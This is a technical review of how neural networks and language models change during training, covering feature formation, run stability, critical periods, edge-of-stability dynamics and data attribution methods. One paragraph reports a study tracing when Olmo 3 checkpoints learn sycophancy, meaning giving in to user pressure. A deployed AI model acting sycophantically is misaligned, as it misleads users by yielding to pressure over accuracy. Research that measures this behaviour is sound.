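The simplest remedy is to train a new probe at every checkpoint. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the representation. Each probe learns its own direction, so it doesn't matter if the feature has moved. But a probe can score well by memorising which words are usually nouns. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If a probe is right 90% of the time on the real task and 70% on the control task, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 20 percentage points. Even high selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the property, and each probe tests only for the property researchers chose.

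Other methods compare whole representations. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured the cosine similarity between a model's middle-layer representations of the same text at different checkpoints. Cosine similarity is 1 if two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Rotating all the representations together can lower it without any loss of information.

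Comparing the representations of different inputs at a single checkpoint avoids this problem, since a rotation leaves the angles between them unchanged. Xu and colleagues took the tokens that most strongly activate a feature in the finished model and measured how similar those tokens' representations were to one another at each earlier checkpoint. Because they chose the tokens using the finished model, this method can't detect a feature that formed early and later disappeared.

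A sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of properties to test. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the representation has dimensions, and reconstructs each representation from a few of them. Autoencoders trained separately at two checkpoints produce dictionaries whose entries don't correspond. Xu and colleagues therefore start each autoencoder from the one for the previous checkpoint, so that an entry can keep its place in the dictionary as training continues.

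Some differences between dictionaries come from the autoencoders themselves. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained autoencoders on a Pythia model with fixed parameters. Features that responded more consistently to one part of speech after 5% of the autoencoder's training also tended to do so at the end (rank correlation 0.41). According to Yang's theory, random initial values help determine which direction each feature takes.

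A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\,a_c(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a_c(x)=D_c\,f(x)+b_c$$

Here a_c(x) is the representation of token x at checkpoint c, and f(x) is a list of feature activations that all checkpoints share. The function σ sets weak activations to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c, and the decoder contains a direction for every feature. The terms b and b_c are constants.

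For example, the French feature might have an activation of 2 on some word and the directions (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) at three checkpoints. It then adds (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) to the three reconstructions. The lengths of the directions, 0, 0.5 and 1, show that the feature appears and grows stronger. The crosscoder treats it as the same feature even though its direction turns by 90° between the second and third checkpoints.

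In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To check that the length of a feature's direction measures the feature's strength, they trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. Longer directions went with smaller probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.87.

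Shared activations can mislead when a feature changes scope. If a feature responds only to "cat" early in training and later also to "kitten", the crosscoder has to describe it either as one feature with a compromise activation or as two features, one replacing the other. Ge and colleagues argue that its training objective discourages both wrongly merging features and needlessly splitting them, but they saw some splitting among very active features.

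### Simple statistics first

In its first few hundred steps, a language model mostly learns how often each token occurs (unigram statistics) and which tokens tend to follow which (bigram statistics). In 2023, Maria Refinetti and colleagues found that other networks also learn simpler statistics first. Early in training, networks trained on simplified copies of a dataset, which matched only some of its statistics, did about as well on the real data as networks trained on the real data.

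In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training models on real data and testing them on simplified data. For language, they generated text from the unigram or bigram statistics of Pythia's training data. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it, so the pairs are realistic but the sentences make no sense. Bigram statistics give the best possible predictions for such text, and a model that relies on grammar and meaning will predict it less accurately.

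The loss of the Pythia models on unigram and bigram text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. It reached its low point earlier for unigram text. The rise shows that the models had begun to rely on something more complex. Later the loss fell again, probably because of in-context learning. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves, and a longer learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change their shape.

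Belrose and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use simple statistics by editing images from one class so that the averages and correlations of their pixels matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the second class, although the original objects were still there. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

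Belrose and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. For a single input x with mean μ, a Taylor series splits the average loss into

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu)+\frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]+\frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3]+\dots$$

The first term depends only on the mean, the second also on the variance, and the third on how lopsided the data are. The divisors grow quickly (2, 6, 24, 120), so the simplest statistics should account for most of the loss at the start. For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. This notion of simplicity differs from the number of effective units in saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and it does not require assuming small initial weights.

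Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the loss on each of 1 million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. The loss on a single token often jumped up or down at similar points in different runs. A later checkpoint can therefore be better on average but worse at predicting many individual tokens.

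### From tokens to concepts

Features change in a similar order, from single words towards meanings. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on checkpoints of Japanese–English models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. Up to 400 million training tokens, most features in a middle layer of the largest model responded to an incoherent mixture of words from both languages. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, features increasingly specialised in one language. One feature, for example, responded to "give", "gave" and "given". After 4 billion tokens, more features responded to both languages again, but to words with related meanings, such as "assign" and its Japanese equivalent.

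In *How LLMs Learn* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Inaba, Inui and colleagues sorted 100 features by hand at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Features for single tokens became more common until the middle of training, and features for concepts increased later.

Xu and colleagues also found that concept features came after token features, but in their Pythia model many token features existed before any training. Their result may differ from that of Inaba and colleagues, who looked at middle layers, because they examined layer 4 of 24, where a representation still depends heavily on the token itself even if the weights are random. Ge and colleagues similarly report that most features in the first two layers of the small Pythia model exist from the start, whereas many in the middle layers begin to form around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens.

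Ge and colleagues found that more complex features tended to peak later in training, but the relationship was weak. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, based on the texts that activated each feature most. The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

A feature can also form at a different time from the circuit it seems to belong to. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features associated with the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although induction heads form in Pythia models by about step 1,000. The later features may reflect more specialised uses of induction, or the rule that Ge and colleagues used to identify induction features may have missed earlier ones.

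Bayazit and colleagues examined which features matter for making verbs agree with their subjects. At each of three checkpoints, they estimated how much switching off a feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided that effect by the feature's total across all three. The table gives the resulting shares for some features of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
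|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then remained stable. The prepositions feature therefore became important long after the model could do the task. The shares compare a feature only with itself at other checkpoints, so a share of 0.99 doesn't mean that prepositions matter more than plural nouns.

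Inaba and colleagues tested whether late features are useful by taking the activity of 5,000 features from the finished model and adding it, at a tenth of its strength, to a checkpoint at 40 billion tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 22.43 to 22.28 with English features, 22.17 with Japanese ones and 21.96 with mixed ones. Even the largest improvement was only about 2%. The added activity also contains the finished model's analysis of the same text, so the result shows that the earlier model can use this information, but not that these features caused its later progress.

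### Pressure on a concept before it is readable

Probes and dictionaries show when a concept has become readable. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tried to detect when the loss first becomes sensitive to the concept. They calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation instead of the parameters. This gradient shows which changes to the representation would affect the next-token prediction most. They then measured how much of the gradient lies along the directions a probe uses for the concept.

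If a concept takes up 16 of 2,048 dimensions, 16 random directions would capture 0.78% of the squared gradient on average. If the concept's directions capture 6.25%, eight times as much, their score is the base-2 logarithm of 8, which is 3. The "concept energy" is this score minus the score for a control probe's directions, so if the control scores 1, the concept energy is 2.

Wang and colleagues followed 12 properties of words through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For 11 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 in the 1-billion-parameter model, concept energy reached its first clear peak before selectivity rose most steeply. For grammatical and semantic categories, the peak mostly came between steps 64 and 1,000. The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding this order, because it uses only the first clear peak in concept energy, even if there are several, but the steepest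 rise in selectivity, whenever that happens.

After the peak, the two measures often diverged. The energy for parts of speech declined while probes could still read them easily. The energy for word frequency rose again late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that some concepts need continual reinforcement. If so, a concept shouldn't be credited only to the data seen before it became readable, since later data may have kept it in place. But the study measured gradients on a sample of Wikipedia text, and high sensitivity along a direction doesn't show which training examples changed it.

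### Changes in geometry

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Ge and colleagues measured the overlap by calculating how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$d_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here w_i is the direction of feature i, and ŵ_i is the same direction rescaled to length 1. Two features of equal length each have a dimensionality of 1 if they are at right angles and ½ if they point the same way.

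The total over all features fell until around step 1,000 and then rose. In the smaller model it reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues infer that the network squeezes its initial random features together to make room for learned ones. The total depends on the size of the crosscoder's dictionary, so the fall and rise are more informative than the final level.

They also found that most directions from before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those from afterwards. This is weak evidence of a wholesale reorganisation, because many of these features barely existed before step 1,000, and the direction of a near-zero vector has little meaning. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence that established features move.

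Some features need more than one direction. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in artificial text with a fixed line width, which requires counting the characters in the current line. The model learned to arrange the counts in order along a curve, and began to predict line breaks accurately as the curve formed.

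Removing the part of the representation that contains the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing damage later, so the model probably learned to use the curve. The loss surface also curved downwards in one direction for a while, and the attention weights changed in a low-rank way, as they would when leaving a saddle point. Smaller initial weights delayed the change. The experiment connects the theory of plateaus with a visible change in a representation, though only in a small model with one task.

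Yang proposes a more general signal for the moment when a representation first separates into groups. The method attaches a clustering model to the network without affecting its training. All the cluster centres start at the average representation. They stay together as long as β, which sets how narrow the clusters are, remains below a critical value:

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where λ_max is the variance of the representations along the direction in which they vary most. If β is 0.2 and this variance is 4, the critical value is 0.25 and the centres stay together. If training raises the variance to 10, the critical value falls to 0.1 and the centres begin to move apart. Mathematicians call such a splitting of one stable state into several a bifurcation.

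Researchers can compute this signal without knowing the concepts in advance, but it can come far too early to be a useful forecast. In one grokking experiment, β passed the critical value within about 40 steps, but the clusters became distinct only thousands of steps later. The delay was longer with weaker weight decay, and none of the three runs without weight decay completed the change. The direction of greatest variance also may not match a concept a person would recognise.

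In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues describe the final geometry rather than when it changes. Their canonical representation hypothesis predicts that a layer's activity, its weights, and the gradients that reach its neurons all become aligned during training. For example, if activity varies nine times as much along one direction as along another, the gradients should too. The hypothesis consists of six relations, one for each of the three pairs on each side of the layer.

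Ziyin and colleagues prove that the alignment can result from a balance between random noise in the gradients and a penalty on large weights. An aligned network ignores variations in the input that don't matter for its task. In layers where the alignment is imperfect, they predict power laws instead of simple proportions. The hypothesis covers "most hidden layers", but they leave extending it to networks with attention for future work, so it can't yet explain the order in which language models acquire features.

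### Abilities that prompts do not reveal

A representation can support an ability before the model shows that ability in response to ordinary prompts. Core Francisco Park and colleagues studied this in 2024 with small image generators trained on artificial pictures. They plotted each model's progress in a "concept space" with one axis for each independent property of the pictures, such as colour or size. How quickly a model learned a property depended on how strongly differences in that property affected the data.

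The paths through this space sometimes turned suddenly. At those points, the researchers could make a model combine properties correctly by intervening on its internal activity, although prompts alone still failed. The model had developed the ability to vary the property before it could reliably connect that ability with the prompt. The experiments used toy data, so it is an open question whether language models behave similarly. If they do, tests that rely on prompts could lead researchers to conclude that an ability formed at a later stage of training, when that stage only made it accessible.

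### When components change and abilities stay

Most features last once they have formed. Ge and colleagues report that the typical learned feature was present in over 60% of their 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed in that period had to last almost to the end of training to be present in over 60% of them all.

Features that last through training can still change in how much they contribute. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". In the small Pythia model, three features that mark the intervening phrase or its end each contributed most to this task at different points in training. The "woman" feature of Bayazit and colleagues lost most of its influence and later regained some. In an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on agreement mostly levelled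 off after 33 billion tokens, but the representations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters kept using the same overall algorithms for several tasks during training, even as the attention heads that carried out parts of those algorithms changed. A researcher who compared two checkpoints head by head could mistake this change for the model losing one ability and gaining another.

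An attention head's function can also change during training. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2025 that many function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, start out as induction heads. Finding when such a head first became active would therefore show when it became an induction head, and could lead researchers to attribute its present function to the wrong training data.

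## When the outcome of training becomes fixed

Features and attention heads can keep changing until the end of training, but much of the outcome may be settled earlier. Researchers test this by making a small change to a run and checking whether it still reaches the same result. Studies differ in what they count as the same result, because two runs can end with different parameters but the same predictions, or different predictions but the same test score.

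Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn and should output 1 for an input of 1. If both weights start at 0.01, gradient flow takes them both to 1. If both start at −0.01, they go to −1. A change of 0.02 in each starting weight therefore changes each final weight by 2, although the two trained networks compute the same function. If both weights are instead lowered by 0.02 after reaching 0.5, they still go to 1.

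### Forked runs and linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, forked the training of image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps and made two copies. They then finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations. Finally, they mixed the parameters of the two finished networks, θ₁ and θ₂, in 30 different proportions and measured the error of each mixture. The barrier between the networks is

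$$\max_{\alpha}\,E\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big)$$

where E is the error and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the first network. If both networks get 8% of images wrong and the worst mixture gets 40% wrong, the barrier is 32 percentage points. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues called a run stable from step k if copies made at that step ended with a barrier below 2 points.

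| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, two copies made at the start of training ended up so far apart that the worst mixture of their weights did no better than random guessing. Copies made later have less time to separate, which could explain their lower barriers without any change in the network. However, repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run after every fork produced the same barriers.

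These figures are for errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point tested.

A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. In the two-weight network, the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equivalent, but the loss rises from 0 to 0.5 halfway between them, where both weights are 0. Larger networks have similar symmetries, since swapping two neurons along with their weights changes the parameters but not the function. Barez and colleagues describe a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that two solutions must use different mechanisms if no reordering of neurons can make them linearly connected.

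### A single small change

The copies in a forked run receive different batches at every step after the fork. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of one moment by keeping the batches identical and changing the parameters of one copy once, by about one ten-millionth. In VGG-16, a change before about step 2,500 led to a large barrier and to different answers on test images. The same change made later had little effect.

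Zhou and colleagues also tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one example affects others. Its direction varied widely at first, then kept changing but stayed within a narrow cone. They conjecture that training passes from a chaotic phase to a stable one. The step at which this happens is not fixed for a given network. In the forked runs of Frankle and colleagues, VGG-16 was already stable at step 1,000 against a much larger disturbance, although they measured the barrier differently.

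Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing a single weight of ResNet-20 at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Equally small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced one. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better match might exist.

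Unlike in a simple chaotic system, the distance between the runs did not grow exponentially. Larger batches, a slower rise in the learning rate, and wider, shallower networks all reduced the sensitivity. Combining the last two changes reduced it further but did not remove it.

Sensitivity can also return when training moves to a new task. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. Longer pretraining can also reduce stability when OLMo checkpoints are fine-tuned on maths problems. A run that is stable for the rest of pretraining may therefore still be sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning.

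### Critical periods

A critical period is a stretch of development in which a temporary deficit does permanent harm. Kittens with one eye covered early in life, for instance, can permanently lose sight in that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether an image classifier has a similar period. They blurred its training images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They always trained the network for another 160 epochs after removing the blur.

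The network recovered if the image blur ended early. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. In runs where the blur lasted just 40 epochs, it did the most damage when it started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it started much later.

Turning the images upside down or permuting their labels early in training did no lasting harm, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail. The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, so it doesn't depend on the learning rate decreasing during training.

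*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reproduced the effect in linear networks with two pathways, like two eyes. Suppose pathways A and B together must learn a pattern of strength 1, and each starts with a contribution of 0.001. With two layers in each pathway, both contributions grow by the same factor while neither pathway is blocked, and growth stops when their sum reaches 1. The table shows what happens if B cannot learn for a while. Time is in units of τ, as in the section on saddle points.

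| When B is blocked | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% |
| From 0 to 1τ | 88% | 12% |
| From 0 to 3τ | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| After the pattern has been learned | 50% | 50% |

At 1τ the network has learned less than 1% of the pattern and the loss has barely changed, but A already leads B by about seven to one. B can't catch up, because the error that drives its growth disappears once A has learned the pattern.

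In the researchers' simulations of a four-layer network, blocking one pathway early in training left all the patterns in the other pathway. Blocking it midway through training affected only the patterns the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had a negligible effect. The imbalance between the pathways was greater in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) had already reported more lasting damage in deeper nonlinear networks.

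The two-pathway network computes the same overall function whichever pathway it relies on, so this experiment explains a lasting change in the network's internals but not a higher error. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also points out that the effect occurs because one half of the network compensates for a defect deliberately introduced in the other.

Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which a linear network had to fill in the missing entries of 100-by-100 tables. They trained it first on one table and then on a simpler one. When 2,000 entries of each table were known, long training on the first table permanently worsened the results on the second. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the network recovered completely. Training on the first table did lasting harm only when the known entries of the second could be fitted in many ways.

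### Ten runs of the same language model

Many experiments of this kind would take too much compute with language models, but researchers can compare whole runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds per size, giving ten runs per size when the originals are included. The seed determined both the initial weights and the contents of the batches, so a difference between runs could come from either.

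The researchers measured how often two training runs with different seeds chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. If two runs agree on 70% of questions and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until step 143,000. The early peak probably occurred because the runs defaulted to the same wrong answer.

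Each run's answers increasingly matched its own final answers until the end of training. The individual answers were therefore still changing after 7% of training, even though the disagreement between seeds was already established.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of these runs at each model size. The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they all learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though every run's loss was falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. The runs agreed most in their predictions of common words. For rare tokens, the finished models were less alike than they had been before training.

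Average test scores were much more consistent than individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the fifty runs, both of models with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics of their weights, such as size and variance, began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores did. But the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, by which point stopping a bad run would save little.

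### Steps that are too long for the curvature

Loss spikes are a reminder that training can become unstable without any deliberate disturbance. One cause is a curvature above 2/η, the limit for gradient descent on a quadratic loss. If the curvature is h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. For a learning rate of η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200, and a starting distance of 1, this gives:

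| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

A negative factor means that the parameter jumps to the other side of the minimum at every step.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss, in networks trained on the full dataset at every step. Sharpness tended to rise as long as training was stable. In one VGG network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

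With a learning rate of 0.01, another network reached a sharpness of 200 and began to oscillate along the steepest direction, with growing swings. The loss spiked about 215 steps later. Sharpness then stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling overall, with short rises. On a quadratic loss, the network would have diverged. The researchers call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate by a third, sharpness started to rise again towards the new limit of 300.

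Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training survives. In a real network, the curvature differs from place to place, like a valley that is narrow in some parts and wide in others. If the parameters are at a distance x from the valley floor, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. Each step therefore also moves the parameters towards a wider part of the valley. The jumps from side to side cancel out because x keeps changing sign, but x² is always positive, so the push towards lower sharpness adds up. In simplified form,

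$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\frac{\beta x_t^2}{2}\right)$$

where y is the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, α is the tendency of training to increase sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. Suppose η is 0.01, α is 50 and β is 10,000. While x is close to 0, sharpness rises by 0.5 per step. Once it passes 200, the oscillation grows, and when x reaches 0.2, sharpness falls by 1.5 per step. When it drops below 200, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

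This analysis covers a single unstable direction. Usually there are several, and their oscillations interact in complex and often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over the oscillations instead of following them. For one unstable direction, the resulting "central flow" is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\theta)\right]$$

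Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Sharpness stays at 2/η only when σ² equals 2α/β, which in the example is 0.01, corresponding to an oscillation of 0.1. In experiments with several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the averaged path of training, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away. Training can therefore follow a predictable path on average even when its individual steps are chaotic. The derivation is heuristic and applies only to training on the full dataset.

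Later work extends these results to more realistic training. With small batches, ordinary sharpness usually settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found that "batch sharpness", the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, settles at 2/η instead. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap between ordinary sharpness and 2/η, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds the effect of momentum. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) uses a measure that takes less compute to show that rising sharpness and the edge of stability also occur during pretraining and midtraining of OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

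The reason sharpness rises in the first place is less clear. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it rises more in deeper networks and with more data and larger batches. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier theories assumed the rise without specifying its mechanism.

### Three claims about early training

Three claims about early training need different evidence, though people often confuse them: that it is unstable, that it is decisive, and that early data matter most.

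The evidence for instability is strong in image classifiers, where changing one weight at the start can lead to a different solution. The evidence in language models is less direct. The Pythia runs differ in all their initial weights and batches, so they show how much runs can vary but not how small a change can lead to a different solution. Instability isn't limited to early training, since networks can spend most of a run at the edge of stability.

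Early training is decisive only if it determines something that matters about the finished model, and a different solution may be just as good. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that networks trained to convergence differed very little in their true accuracy, and that most of the variation in their scores came from the choice of test examples. The results with blurred images are the best evidence for a decisive early period, but the experiment with incomplete tables suggests that plentiful later data can undo early damage.

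Some behaviour also takes shape late. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which questions led checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to give in to pressure from a user. Through the first two stages of pretraining, this pattern correlated at most 0.15 with that of the finished base model. The correlation rose mainly in the third stage, reaching 0.65 by step 9,000.

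An experiment can show that early data matter most only by presenting the same data at different times and comparing the results. Achille and colleagues did this with blur and found that networks were most sensitive early in training. But blur degrades every image, and other changes to the data had no lasting effect. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia models were no more likely to memorise passages from early in training than from late. *Lost but not erased* (2026) looks for a subtler effect, internal traces of a forgotten first language in speech models. It attributes critical periods to pressure to preserve a stable statistical foundation.

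Instability can make it harder to tell whether early data helped, and it adds to the error of methods that attribute results to data. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studied models with 154 million parameters that trained briefly on artificial languages, such as sequences of nested brackets, before learning a natural language. The researchers ran each setup three times. In some setups, the artificial language made later learning more efficient in one run and less efficient in another, so a single run wasn't enough to tell whether it helped.

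## How a result can be attributed to data or to a stage of training

To say that certain data made a model better or worse is to compare it with a model that trained without them. Statisticians express such comparisons as potential outcomes, a framework associated with Donald Rubin. Let Y(1) be the model's behaviour after the actual training, and Y(0) what that behaviour would have been without the item in question, which can be one example, a dataset or a whole stage. The causal effect of the item is

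$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

If a model gives the right answer a log-probability of −0.5, and would have given it −1.2 without a certain stage of training, the effect of that stage is +0.7. Researchers can observe only the first value, because the model without that stage doesn't exist. To get the second value, they have to train that model or estimate how it would behave.

### What "without" means

Y(0) has no value until someone decides what happens in place of the missing item. Take the single parameter from the first section, which moves a fifth of the way to its target at every step. Suppose it starts at 0, spends ten steps on data with a target of 3, then five steps on data with a target of 1, and ends at 1.55. The contribution of the first stage depends on the comparison:

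| In place of the first stage | Second stage | Final parameter | Effect of the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs again from the new starting point | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Nothing | Repeats its original updates | −1.13 | 2.68 |
| Ten steps with a target of 2 | Runs again from the new starting point | 1.26 | 0.29 |

The second row does not account for how later training responds to what came before. The third is the most useful for a developer choosing between two datasets. Zhang and colleagues use the first, which still leaves some details open. When they skip a whole stage, they start the next one with fresh momentum and a fresh learning-rate schedule, as a developer would for a separate training job. When they skip a few faulty batches within a stage, they advance the schedule as if those steps had happened.

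Influence can also be measured for one run or averaged over many. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over random initial weights and batch orders. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) keeps the initial weights and batches fixed and removes an example only from the step at which it occurred. Developers need the average when planning their next model, but anyone auditing a released model needs the result for the run that produced it. The two results can differ greatly for data seen early in training, when a tiny change can lead to a different solution.

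### Influence functions

Retraining once for every example is out of the question for large datasets. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model alone. If f is the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a test question, removing the training example z changes it by about

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta^*, z)$$

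where N is the number of training examples, θ\* the best parameters and H the Hessian of the average training loss. At θ\* the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so removing one lets the others move the parameters. The inverse Hessian says how far they move, which is further in directions where the loss is flatter. The gradient of f converts this movement into a change in behaviour.

Suppose a model with one parameter has to predict ten numbers that average 5, and its loss is half the squared error. The best parameter is 5 and the Hessian is 1. If one of the numbers is 14 and we remove it, the formula predicts that the parameter will change by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The remaining nine numbers average 4, so the true change is −1. The prediction is slightly off because the formula estimates the effect of a very small reduction in the number's weight in the loss and extrapolates to full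 removal.

The derivation assumes that there is a single best setting of the parameters, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Deep networks generally violate all three assumptions. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal, and the estimates then depend on that constant.

Influence functions also ignore the order of training. Wang and colleagues point out that two copies of an example get the same score even if one appeared at the beginning of training and the other at the end. When a model is trained on one dataset and then another, the formula assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both together, but Bae and colleagues note that the model may have forgotten part of the first dataset.

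### Following an example through training

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the training run itself. One step on example z lowers the loss on a test example z′ by roughly the learning rate times the similarity of their gradients. TracIn adds up these one-step effects over a set C of saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t\in C}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

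A positive total means that z helped. The calculation needs no Hessian, but it treats every one-step effect as if it lasted to the end of training. In the one-parameter example, a change made 20 steps before the end shrinks to about 1% of its original size, but TracIn would still count it at full size.

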